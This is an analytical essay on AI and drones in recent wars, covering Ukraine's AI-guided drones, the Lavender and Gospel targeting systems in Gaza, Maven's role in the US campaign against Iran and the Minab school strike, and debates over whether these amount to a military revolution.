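Smoke may also hide the truck, or the software may switch to a similar vehicle parked beside it. If a bus pulls up next to the truck after the link is lost, the pilot cannot call off the attack. A person has still chosen the target, though, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would choose the target itself. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it left the final decision to strike to a human operator. Fibre-optic drones, which Russia uses heavily, avoid jamming without any AI by trailing a long cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands.

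The early results of AI guidance were poor. In 2023, Russia and Ukraine both announced drones that could recognise and follow targets. After more than four months at the front, these drones had made no measurable difference, according to Breaking Defense's early 2024 article *The revolution that wasn't*. Videos from Russia's Lancet, a drone that circles before diving on its target, at first showed a box around the target and the words "target locked". By February 2024 these had disappeared from new videos, and several experts thought it likely that Russia had withdrawn the feature. Cost was another obstacle, since armies could instead buy a larger number of simple drones and accept that many would fail.

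The technology was in wider use a year later. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic 2026) describes the Bumblebee, a drone with AI terminal guidance that Eric Schmidt funded and Ukraine began using by early 2025. It had completed more than 1,000 combat flights by that spring and has made thousands since, though these counts do not show how many drones hit their targets. Russian specialists who examined captured Bumblebees praised the quality of their components.

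Ruzic reports that Russia claimed a 77.7% hit rate for the Lancet by mid-2024. This figure is a poor guide to what AI achieves, because Russia makes the weapon, a human operator can guide it, and Russia had probably switched off the automatic tracking for part of that period. If the figure rests on published videos, selective publication could also inflate it. For example, if crews published every hit but only half their misses, a true hit rate of 64% would look like 78%.

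In 2025, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that drones hit their targets 10–20% of the time under manual control and 70–80% of the time with autonomous guidance. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army would need about seven drones per hit under manual control and fewer than two with autonomous guidance. Adding a small computer to each drone would therefore yield as many hits as building five times as many drones. But Bondar's figures did not come from a controlled trial, and there appears to be no public test that compares the two kinds of drone under the same jamming.

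Drones have changed how Russia and Ukraine fight. Zagorodnyuk writes that Russian assault groups now consist of only a handful of soldiers because drones find and attack larger formations before they reach the front. He thinks the present technology favours the defender. Mandle points out that Russia soon built its own drone arsenal, which reduced Ukraine's early lead, and that drones did not make up for Ukraine's shortage of soldiers. Faster targeting increased attackers' losses, but it had not given either side a decisive victory by the spring of 2026.

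### Target lists in Gaza

In Gaza, the most controversial use of AI was to produce targets. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described the systems in *A mass assassination factory* (2023) and *Lavender* (2024), two investigations for +972 Magazine and Local Call that rely on anonymous intelligence officers. The Gospel recommended buildings to strike. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

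According to these officers, the army trained Lavender on information about known militants, and the software then scored everyone else by their similarity to those militants. Changing phones often or sharing a chat group with a militant could raise a person's score. Officers decided what score made someone a target, so they could lengthen the list by lowering the threshold. At one point the list contained 37,000 people. A third system, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when someone on the list entered their family home, where the air force often bombed them.

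The most serious allegations concerned how little the officers checked. A review of several hundred names found that Lavender was correct about 90% of the time, and the army then let officers rely on Lavender's list. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that rate, one person could check all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though the army did not attack everyone listed. The officers also said that early in the war the army was willing to accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant.

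The Israeli military replied that it did not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone was a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts had to establish independently that each target was lawful. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

In both accounts, software organises information about people, and humans approve the strikes. The dispute is over whether the analysts investigated each name or merely accepted it. Records of how long they spent on each name and how many they rejected could help settle this, but Israel has not published them. Without them, outsiders also cannot tell which strikes began with a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel, or compare the civilian toll of those strikes with that of others.

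The gain in speed is better documented, though again by the Israeli side. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that its intelligence staff used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that a new system produced 100 a day during the 2021 fighting. In the war that began in October 2023, the military said it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or almost 430 a day. In 2014 it struck at most 6,000 in 51 days, or fewer than 120 a day.

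AI probably helped Israel keep up this pace, since an air force that needs a week to find each target eventually runs out of them. But the pace also depended on the supply of bombs and on how many civilian deaths commanders would accept. The war went on for two years until a ceasefire in October 2025, when Hamas still controlled part of Gaza.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the Maven Smart System was central to the American campaign. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. By 2026 it could help with almost every step from finding a target to planning the next attack (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

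Maven first combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data. It can list possible targets by type, such as missile batteries or radar stations, and rank them by importance. It then identifies the unit best placed to attack each one and proposes a plan, including the direction of attack and the weapon. An officer can approve the plan on the same screen. After the strike, it can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems for this.

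Anthropic's Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes it as scanning and summarising documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but helped identify points of interest, while the Wall Street Journal listed "target identification" among its uses, as cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). The two accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest can become a target once an officer approves it. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government also acknowledged in a federal lawsuit that it had used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, to enable strikes on Iran.

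American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Albergotti's sources said that the US military had compiled its list of fixed sites in Iran over decades and used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. On the first day, Maven probably helped mainly by quickly ranking known sites and matching them with weapons, rather than by finding new ones. The attack also needed enough aircraft and missiles to hit 1,000 places.

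Maven's speed is more impressive than its accuracy in recognising objects. According to Military Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Palantir may have improved the software since, but the Pentagon has released no figure for its accuracy in Iran.

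By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command sites and 1,500 air-defence sites. Maven supported almost all the US strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), which cites Reuters. US officials said this speed helped them disable Iranian forces faster than Iran could rebuild them. The totals do not show how many targets were destroyed, how many were repeats or how many mattered to Iran's ability to fight.

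By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war continued. In late November, O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and that the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil exports, remained effectively blockaded. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Maven helped US forces work through their target list, but this did not bring the result their government wanted, although a slower campaign might have gone worse for the United States.

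### The strike on the school in Minab

One of the targets on the first day was Shajareh Tayyebeh, an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the dead at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media gave a total of 182, according to Egypt Independent. Four months later, Associated Press (2026) found that there was still no final accounting of what had happened.

The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. Walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. These details come from *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), an account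 of a Bloomberg investigation. The database still described the whole site as military, and officers kept confirming it as a valid target, as Senator Kaine's office complained in a letter to the defence secretary.

President Trump said in March that he believed Iran itself had bombed the school, but by then a preliminary military assessment had found the United States at fault. US officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. Albergotti's sources also blamed the people who had compiled the target list. They argued that AI might have prevented the strike, because software can compare old and new satellite images or run an internet search. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

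The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September gave AI a larger share of the blame. They cited bad intelligence, old satellite images and too much trust in Maven. Planners had entered the Minab site into Maven with other possible targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected the software to flag old or contradictory records, for reasons that are unclear. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and the demand for an overwhelming first attack left less time for checks. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

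These accounts are more compatible than the argument over blame suggests. Maven did not create the false record, and the United States has made similar mistakes without it. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 American strike that killed ten civilians. But software that turns old records into strike plans in minutes makes each bad record more dangerous, especially if users think the software has checked the records.

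Specific warnings might have saved the school, but more time would not necessarily have done so, since reviewers had already missed the change for years. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's own targeting platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%. Torpey reports that the team at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no member of any such team reviewed the site before the launch. Palantir has since added a feature that checks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and it has reportedly caught some.

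During the same period, language models introduced another kind of error by inventing false information, whereas at Minab it was already in the database. Torpey also describes a special operations analyst whose chatbot wrongly reported that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. US forces nearly boarded the ship.

As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published its findings. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and its chief said in May that the inquiry was "coming to an end", as Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported. In October, advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told staff that the report would be withheld until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until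 After the Midterms* (2026).

In September, the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the Americans had acted recklessly and had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

Even a full report on Minab would leave Maven's overall error rate unknown. One terrible mistake among 13,000 targets could be a rare exception or the only one that drew a major investigation. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the earlier use of military AI in Somalia and found no sign that it had reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the technology was introduced, though the rise may have had other causes. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk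 is that nobody checks the results of AI-assisted strikes afterwards. In Iran, such a check would include finding out how many of the other targets had records as old as the school's.

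## Is this a revolution in military affairs?

People who argue about this question often mean different things. Some claim that cheap drones have already made older ways of fighting uncompetitive. Others say AI has already done so, and a third group expects this from far more capable AI that would take over decisions people make now. The war in Ukraine is mainly evidence about drones rather than AI, since human pilots still fly most of them. The American campaign in Iran is better evidence about AI, because Maven supported almost all the US strikes. No battle so far can settle the claim about future AI, so it rests on arguments about decision-making and how armed forces change. Krepinevich's four tests (technology, systems, operating concepts and organisation) give a different result for each claim.

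### New technology and new systems

Few people dispute that drones pass the first two tests. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) puts Ukraine's use at about 9,000 a day, and no army had fought with drones on that scale before. Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, interviewed soldiers, officials and manufacturers for the paper, which the Carnegie Endowment published in August.

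The evidence for AI is more mixed. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law supplies guidance modules for $300 per drone. But American weapons have used automatic target recognition and terminal guidance for decades, and Steckler thinks the main novelty is the low price and large scale. Ukraine also trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which suggests that drones can't yet fly themselves well. In January 2026, The Fourth Law's chief executive called the state of drone swarming "overstated".

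AI has made a bigger difference to the number of targets a military can process. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the Pentagon, said that image recognition raised the US military's capacity from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. This is more than a fiftyfold gain in targets processed. Krepinevich associated revolutions with tenfold gains in military effectiveness, which does not rise in proportion to the number of targets processed. Steckler compares counts of targets processed to the counts of sorties and bombs in Vietnam, which were a poor measure of success.

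In *What Military Revolution?*, Greenwood, a retired Marine colonel, repeats a list of six inventions whose effects military thinkers overestimated at the time: dynamite, the machine gun, the naval torpedo, the aeroplane, strategic bombing and the atom bomb. Several of these did change war enormously, so the list is better evidence that enthusiasts exaggerate than that new weapons do not matter. As an example of great military change without new technology, Greenwood cites the forced conscription that tripled the size of the French army in less than a year.

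### Why established doctrine might be failing

Zagorodnyuk bases the case for a revolution on operating concepts. Since the 1990s, Western forces have planned to win control of the air with a few excellent aircraft, then concentrate ground forces and break through under air cover. Zagorodnyuk argues that cheap drones make each step unreliable.

Control of the air used to extend to every altitude. Fighters can now clear the sky of enemy aircraft but still be unable to stop a drone fifty metres above a trench. Zagorodnyuk calls this the fragmentation of the air domain: each layer needs its own sensors and defences, and controlling one does not give control of the others. The war with Iran supports this point, because Iranian Shahed drones hit military bases and infrastructure despite American air power. A smaller incident in September 2025, when nineteen Russian drones entered Poland, also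 supports it. NATO members intercepted the drones, but this cost far more than the drones did, and nobody knows how the same air forces would have coped with hundreds.

Drones also do work that used to require crewed aircraft. Ukraine's "mid-strike" drones attack supply depots, command posts and reserves 30 to 300 kilometres behind the front. NATO doctrine assigns many of these targets to expensive missiles and to crewed aircraft, which it assumes can survive the trip.

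On the ground, drones make it dangerous for any army to gather for an attack, whereas Zagorodnyuk notes that earlier revolutions generally helped the attacker. The speed of change also matters. Ukrainian brigades alter drones in their own workshops within weeks or days. According to Steckler, Ukraine has cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. One soldier said that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it," which is sensible for a $500 drone but not for a fighter jet.

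Zagorodnyuk rejects the idea that drones are only "poor man's airpower", a substitute for the proper air force Ukraine lacks. He concedes that they began that way, but argues that Ukraine's early converted Chinese drones were no more the final form of the weapon than the first muskets were the final form of the gun. He also accepts that tanks and artillery remain necessary, but notes that earlier revolutions did not replace every older weapon either.

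The weakest step in the argument is inferring from what happened in Ukraine that Western doctrine has failed. The doctrine may have stopped working, or perhaps neither army there could carry it out.

### The comparison with earlier wars

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, made the best-known case against a revolution in *Back in the Trenches* (Foreign Affairs, 2023). He argues that many of the tools used in Ukraine are new but have mostly produced familiar results. *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023), a shorter version, gives the figures.

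Few people called the tank obsolete when Britain lost 98% of its tanks in four days at Amiens in 1918, or when Germany lost 113% of its starting stock in 1943 and 122% in 1944. Russia and Ukraine each lost more than half their starting tanks in the first year and a half of their war, and many people took this as a sign that the tank was finished.

Later figures fit this comparison. The U.S. Army's *Historical Armor Losses* puts Russia's losses at 4,030 tanks by June 2025, or 121–143% of its operational tanks at the start of the invasion. That is about 40% a year over more than three years, roughly a third of the German rate in 1943. But a low loss rate could mean either that tanks are surviving well or that commanders no longer dare to use them in large numbers. Russia's turn to assault groups of a few soldiers suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

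Biddle also compares artillery across wars. He estimates that Ukrainian guns, with drones spotting for them, caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. He sees this as steady growth of about 0.05 casualties per hundred rounds each year. The increase from three to eight over eighty years is also far less than tenfold.

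The estimate uses the Ukrainian defence ministry's count of Russian casualties. If the true number were half as large, the rate would fall to four casualties per hundred rounds, and Biddle's case would be stronger. However, the average may not show a large increase in the effect of some rounds. Suppose drones guided a quarter of the rounds, and these caused 20 casualties per hundred while the rest caused four. The overall average would still be eight, even though drones had made artillery five times as deadly where crews used them.

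Biddle attributes the modest results to force employment, the way an army uses its troops and weapons. A shell that kills everyone within 20 metres may kill ten soldiers who stand together, but only one if they stand 50 metres apart. Armies have responded to each increase in firepower by spreading out, taking cover and hiding, and Biddle thinks they are doing so again.

In an earlier article for War on the Rocks, he compared different parts of the front. Russian forces advanced quickly in the north, where Ukraine had too few defenders, and in the south, where its defences were shallow and unprepared. In the east, they faced deep, well-prepared positions and could advance only through cautious attacks with heavy fire support. Tanks and modern missiles were present in both the breakthroughs and the stalemates, so their presence alone cannot explain the difference.

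The war has since become harder to reconcile with Biddle's argument. By some estimates, artillery was causing as many as 80–90% of Ukrainian casualties in 2023, but by the end of 2025 small drones were causing up to 70% of casualties on parts of the front. Biddle could still answer that the front line moves as slowly as before. But Zagorodnyuk argues that a brigade that survives by dispersing into groups of five can no longer attack as a brigade. He considers this adaptation to be the revolution itself, though Biddle treats it as a reason to doubt that one is happening.

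### New weapons or weak armies?

Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, offer another explanation for the stalemate. They teach at American military colleges and declared a drone revolution in 2025, but have since changed their minds. They draw an analogy with medieval cavalry. They follow historians who think knights dominated Europe because infantry had become worse, rather than because the stirrup made knights unbeatable, as an older theory held. The Western Roman Empire had collected the taxes and run the training that disciplined foot soldiers needed, and after it collapsed nobody could do so on that scale. When the Swiss rebuilt such infantry, their pikemen defeated mounted knights without any technological breakthrough.

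They argue that drones have likewise flourished because Russia manoeuvres badly. In 2022 its tanks drove towards Kyiv ahead of their supplies and without enough infantry to protect them, and its air force gave them little sustained support. Russia then fell back on static warfare, in which drone crews can work from prepared hiding places against an enemy that stays put. A better army would move fast, overrun the crews and bomb their control posts, so that drones would still be deadly but would no longer dominate.

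This explanation is possible but untested. Salinas and LeVay acknowledge that two moving armies with drones have not yet met in a large battle before either had dug in. Their explanation also concentrates on Russia, although Ukraine has not been able to break through and keep advancing either. The argument is hard to refute if any army that fails to manoeuvre under drones is judged incompetent because it failed. Salinas and LeVay also wonder whether they judged Russia too much by Western expectations of quick wars with few casualties.

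The two wars with Iran test only part of the theory. In June 2025, Israel used small drones and special forces to weaken Iran's air defences, and its jets then did most of the damage. This suggests that a capable air force can still dominate an enemy that has hundreds of thousands of drones. The 2026 war showed that this dominance does not stop cheap drones from hitting bases and infrastructure. Neither war shows whether a modern armoured division could advance across a front like Ukraine's.

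Mandle and Greenwood argue that a revolution should change the outcomes of wars, and that drones have not given either side a decisive victory. But this standard is too demanding if both sides have drones. Two armies that adopt the same new methods may fight each other to a standstill, even if either would quickly beat an army that had not adopted them. Krepinevich's definition depends on how the army without the new methods would do. Mandle's better argument is that countermeasures, from jammers to lasers, have followed each new drone and could make the advantage temporary.

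### Would drones decide a war in the Pacific?

Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at RUSI, accepts that small drones have fundamentally changed infantry combat. But in *America's Drone Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), he argues that they would matter far less in a war between the United States and China, which would take place mostly in the air and at sea.

Small drones would be less useful in a Pacific war than in Ukraine, mainly because of distance. The longest-range fibre-optic drones in common use in Ukraine reach about 24 kilometres. American fighters can operate 560 to 970 kilometres from base without refuelling, and even this is too short for the Pacific. Small drones also cannot intercept a ballistic missile or catch a jet at high altitude. The aircraft and missiles that can do these jobs are expensive with or without AI, and the United States has too few of them. Bronk does think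 hundreds of thousands of small drones could help repel a landing on Taiwan's beaches.

China appears to agree with him about priorities. It has the world's largest drone industry, yet its armed forces concentrate on crewed aircraft, large warships and missiles. It should have about 1,000 J-20 stealth fighters by 2030. It has about 60 modern radar aircraft, which watch the sky and direct other planes, while the US Air Force has 16 ageing ones that still work. These purchases are evidence against a drone revolution, but governments order ships and fighters years in advance. China's factories could also let it switch to drones faster than any other country.

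RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'*, which Bronk also wrote, applies the argument to Europe. Drones kill so many Russian soldiers partly because mines slow them down and artillery forces them to scatter. If NATO bought drones instead of shells and missiles, Russia could cope with the drones more easily, especially since it now has the most experienced anti-drone defences in the world. Once a NATO air force had suppressed Russian air defences, guided bombs costing $20,000–30,000 each could destroy bunkers and command posts that small drones barely damage. Russia's heavy glide bombs already destroy Ukrainian fortifications this way, and Bronk considers them a greater threat to dug-in troops than drones are.

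Zagorodnyuk would reply that range is improving. Russia steered long-range drones by live video over the Starlink satellite network until Ukraine managed to restrict this in February 2026. But longer range costs more. CIMSEC's *Mass Drones to Save Missiles* notes that a Shahed-type drone, with a range of up to about 3,000 kilometres, can approach Ukrainian targets from many directions, but a similar drone launched from Guam would have to fly almost straight to its target. It still recommends a mix of drones and missiles, because every target a drone can destroy saves a scarce missile. If Bronk is right about the Pacific and Zagorodnyuk about Ukraine, there has been a revolution in land warfare and a much smaller change at sea.

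### Organisation, the hardest test

Reorganising armed forces is harder than buying new weapons, which a government can do in a year, because it deprives some people of money, rank and influence. Krepinevich's best example, the panzer division, required the German army to make its other units keep up with the tanks.

Ukraine comes closest to a comparable change. It has created a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, and a fifth of its military personnel serve in drone units. Russia founded its Rubicon centre for drone warfare in 2024 and has moved to bring drone units under central control. Mandle takes this centralisation as evidence that the early, independent drone teams were a stopgap. But it could equally mean that drones have become a permanent part of the armed forces. Germany's tanks became far more dangerous when they got their own divisions. If this kind of reorganisation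 is the test, there is a fairly good case that drones have brought about a revolution in Ukraine.

The United States offers a less encouraging example. In Iraq in 2006, an army task force combined drones with Apache helicopters, and its commander said that this raised the success rate of missions from 80% to as much as 95%. The task force succeeded because it kept experimenting. The army tried the pairing again in 2014, but only as a stopgap after it gave up its old scout helicopters. It treated the drone as an extra sensor for the helicopter pilot, and it chose the Shadow, an ageing model that took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that an Apache could handle. Units began to leave their Shadows behind when they went to war. The army still named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing, and continued the programme until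 2025.

AI meets this test less well than drones do. CSET applied the four elements to the United States and China and found rapid but uneven progress in technology, some progress in military systems, and very little in operations or organisation. Neither country had changed its military organisation because of AI. The assessment is early, and some of its technical doubts are out of date now that Maven uses language models. Its finding on organisation has held up better. Maven lets American officers find, rank and assign targets much faster, but they still work in the same kind of headquarters and send orders to the same kinds of squadron. Steckler concludes that Maven has not changed how America fights.

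### Who can adopt a new way of fighting?

In Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, whether armed forces adopt an innovation depends on how much money it requires and how much they must change their organisation to use it. If an innovation is cheap and requires little change, almost everyone adopts it and nobody keeps an advantage for long. If it is expensive but fits existing habits, rich states benefit. If it is cheap but disruptive, flexible newcomers can overtake rich states that are slow to change. Aircraft carriers were both expensive and disruptive, so very few navies ever mastered them.

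FPV drones have spread quickly because they are cheap and a unit can use a few of them without much reorganisation. Reorganising a whole army around them is much more disruptive. AI software is also cheap to copy, but to use it, officers have to share data, trust its output and give up some of their own work. Money therefore may not be the main obstacle for the United States. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at only about 1% of the American defence budget and described the rivalry with China as an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding similarly argues that, for technology in general, a state gains more from spreading an invention widely than from inventing it first.

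Steckler identifies eight barriers to this spread in the US military, using autonomous drones as the test case, and considers which of them a major war would remove.

| Barrier | Example | In a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best recognition software performs about 30% worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory | Money and talent would help, but the hardest problems might remain |
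| Culture | The army kept the Apache–Shadow pairing for a decade | Resistance would fade after early losses |
| Bureaucracy | The Replicator programme promised thousands of drones within two years and delivered hundreds | Procedures would speed up |
| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the air force from retiring an old surveillance drone | Opposition would collapse quickly |
| Industry | American manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | Shortages would last for years |
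| Testing | A robotic navy helicopter first flew in 2013 but entered service only in 2019 | Tests would be shorter, but some would remain |
| Integration | A warship captain facing Houthi attacks in 2024 postponed an AI update | Training and new doctrine would still take time |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Approval might be faster, but commanders would keep control |

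Some barriers are justified. The warship captain had good reason to distrust software the crew had never used in combat. In 2025 the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by almost 74% and its budget by 80%. The cuts may get new systems to the troops sooner, but the troops may then leave them unused, as they did with the Shadow.

The US military can also move fast. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 to build LUCAS, an attack drone copied from the Iranian Shahed. LUCAS was flying in combat less than a year later. But it required little new thinking about how to fight, since Iran and Russia had already shown how to use such a weapon.

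Ruzic argues that Russia adapts faster because sanctions and losses force it to accept failure, while Western programmes typically take five to ten years to go from idea to use. His main example is the Lancet, whose makers respond to complaints from the front within weeks. But the same pressure also forced Russia to smuggle in components, and pressure alone cannot give a country the chips or engineers it lacks.

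### China's "intelligentized" warfare

China has the most ambitious official programme for military AI. Its strategists call the next stage of war "intelligentized", following mechanised war and then "informatized" war, in which the aim is to control information. In intelligentized war, AI would help all parts of the armed forces to sense, decide and act. Some Chinese writers also want to use AI in the "cognitive domain", which CSET says includes an opponent's psychology, perception of information and brain function.

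China's military AI programme relies on three arrangements, according to Ruzic. Under "military-civil fusion", commercial AI reaches the armed forces through permanent channels. The state also sets common technical standards for civilian and military AI, and it funds the field in peace and war. In March 2026, off the coast near Zhuhai, China demonstrated uncrewed boats that used AI to patrol together and intercept other vessels.

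A newer idea is "dissipative warfare", which Wang Ronghui described in the armed forces' newspaper, PLA Daily, in 2023 and 2025. The aim is to create disorder in an enemy's military, political and economic systems faster than the enemy can restore order. Ruzic thinks that Wang sees Western review procedures as a weakness to exploit. For example, if an American headquarters needed thirty minutes to check and approve a response, and China could change the situation every ten, each order would be three changes out of date when it went out.

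Two newspaper articles are limited evidence of China's war plans, though, and Ruzic acknowledges that he inferred his account of China from public signs because its military institutions are opaque. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its forces lack the combat feedback that drives adaptation in Ukraine. Its programme meets the test of operating concepts on paper, but CSET found no matching change in organisation. China's spending on fighters and destroyers also suggests that its leaders do not expect AI to replace these weapons soon.

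### Does the technology level the field?

Scharre (2026) argues that the United States is losing the technological dominance it has long relied on. It once had a large lead in stealth and precision weapons, but cheap drones and AI are also available to smaller states and armed groups. He describes the war with Iran as America's first experience of this new era.

Armed groups also show that cheap weapons make it easier for weak forces to hurt strong ones, though not necessarily to conquer them. The Houthis in Yemen forced the US Navy to fire costly missiles at cheap drones, and rebels in Myanmar have built armed drones with 3D printers and Chinese civilian parts. Mandle cites early reports that 150 drones helped the rebel offensive that overthrew the Syrian government in 2024, but argues that such groups mostly use new tools for old tactics. Greenwood adds that drones cannot hold territory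 or protect a population.

The levelling is also uneven, because drones can narrow the gap between Iran and the United States while giving China a new advantage over both. Drones are widely available, but China makes more than 80% of the world's commercial ones. A long war would favour the country that could replace its losses, and the United States would struggle to do so while it excludes Chinese parts. One manufacturer told Steckler that non-Chinese components cost a hundred times as much. The United States and its allies still dominate the supply of the advanced chips that let a drone recognise targets.

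These examples mostly concern cheap drones. AI may affect the balance of power more through the economy than through weapons. OpenAI gives the example of the marine chronometer, a clock for merchant shipping that let sailors find their longitude and so extended the reach of European navies. A country that used AI to grow much faster could buy more of every kind of weapon. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, expects the military effect to depend on social, organisational, cultural and doctrinal factors, so it again matters who can adopt AI.

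### When machines make the decisions

The claim about future AI is the most radical of the three. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Payne writes that nuclear weapons were arguably less revolutionary than AI. They vastly increased the damage a war could do, but the leaders who controlled them still had human fears and ambitions. AI could change who, or what, does the strategic thinking. According to an NDU Press review (2019) of his book *Strategy, Evolution, and War*, Payne compares AI to the invention of writing, which also altered the psychological basis of strategy. AI would go further, because it can make decisions without human motives.

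Scharre's case for a revolution is about speed and scale. In a 2026 essay for CNAS, a Washington think tank, he writes that the industrial revolution multiplied the physical destruction armies could cause, and he expects AI to transform the thinking side of war. In *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*, he illustrates the advantage with the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi commanders would learn where American troops were and respond, but by then the Americans had moved. An army with much better AI might do this to every opponent. Scharre expects the change to take decades, so Maven's modest effect on the outcome in Iran does not refute him.

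*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds partly because companies operate within stable institutions, which war may not provide. This is a strong objection to automating high-level command, but a weaker one to automating supply, maintenance and staff work, which an armed force does largely within its own institutions. In WWSG's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare*, Scharre expects AI agents to take on such work, as well as cyberattacks, over the next few years.

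Payne has also been wary of hype. At a Carnegie Council (2021) event, he joked that there is always a revolution happening in strategic studies because people have books to sell. But some of the older scepticism is now out of date. *Warbots*, a War on the Rocks review of Payne's book *I, Warbot*, stated flatly that AI cannot strategise. Language models have since played strategic contests against one another, though nobody has shown that they would strategise well in a war. Erskine and Miller's *Computer says, "war"* (2026) examines the prospect that such systems will increasingly influence decisions on whether to go to war.

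Mandle sees no revolution yet but thinks that fully autonomous swarms could cause one. If a swarm could coordinate its attack faster than any human could respond, only another swarm could stop it. An army without swarms could not compete, which would satisfy the definition of a revolution. This holds only if the drones can keep coordinating under attack, but today's swarms are vulnerable to jamming because their members have to communicate.

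Even a very capable AI would revolutionise warfare only if armed forces reorganised to use it. AI might remove some barriers, for instance by making incompatible software work together, but generals would still have to agree to give up units such as tank brigades. Salinas and LeVay point out that handguns appeared in Europe in the mid-fourteenth century and that armies took centuries to develop formations that made full use of them. They expect the transition to AI to be faster.

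The change could also begin before a war makes it visible. The American and Japanese navies both had modern aircraft carriers before they fought each other, and CSET credits the American victory partly to better ideas about how to organise and use them. Japan had good ideas too, and at Pearl Harbor it became the first to send six carriers into battle together. Both navies had developed many of their ideas in peacetime, when most admirals still expected battleships to decide the next war. For AI, CSET suggests watching for new doctrine that changes how forces train, and for test methods reliable enough for commanders to depend on the results.

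## Could AI expose nuclear forces to a disarming strike?

If AI helped an attacker find and destroy nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons, it would lower F, the crisis model's term for the loss expected after striking first. A state would then need less fear of being attacked to prefer striking first to waiting.

To disarm a nuclear-armed enemy, an attacker would have to destroy its missile silos, sink its submarines, hit its mobile launchers, stop it from launching on warning, and shoot down any surviving missiles, all almost at once. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that cost rather than physics has prevented this, and that a large lead in AI could make it affordable from the mid-2030s. However, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026 that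 second-strike forces would probably survive, because an attacker would need near certainty, which defenders have cheap ways to deny it.

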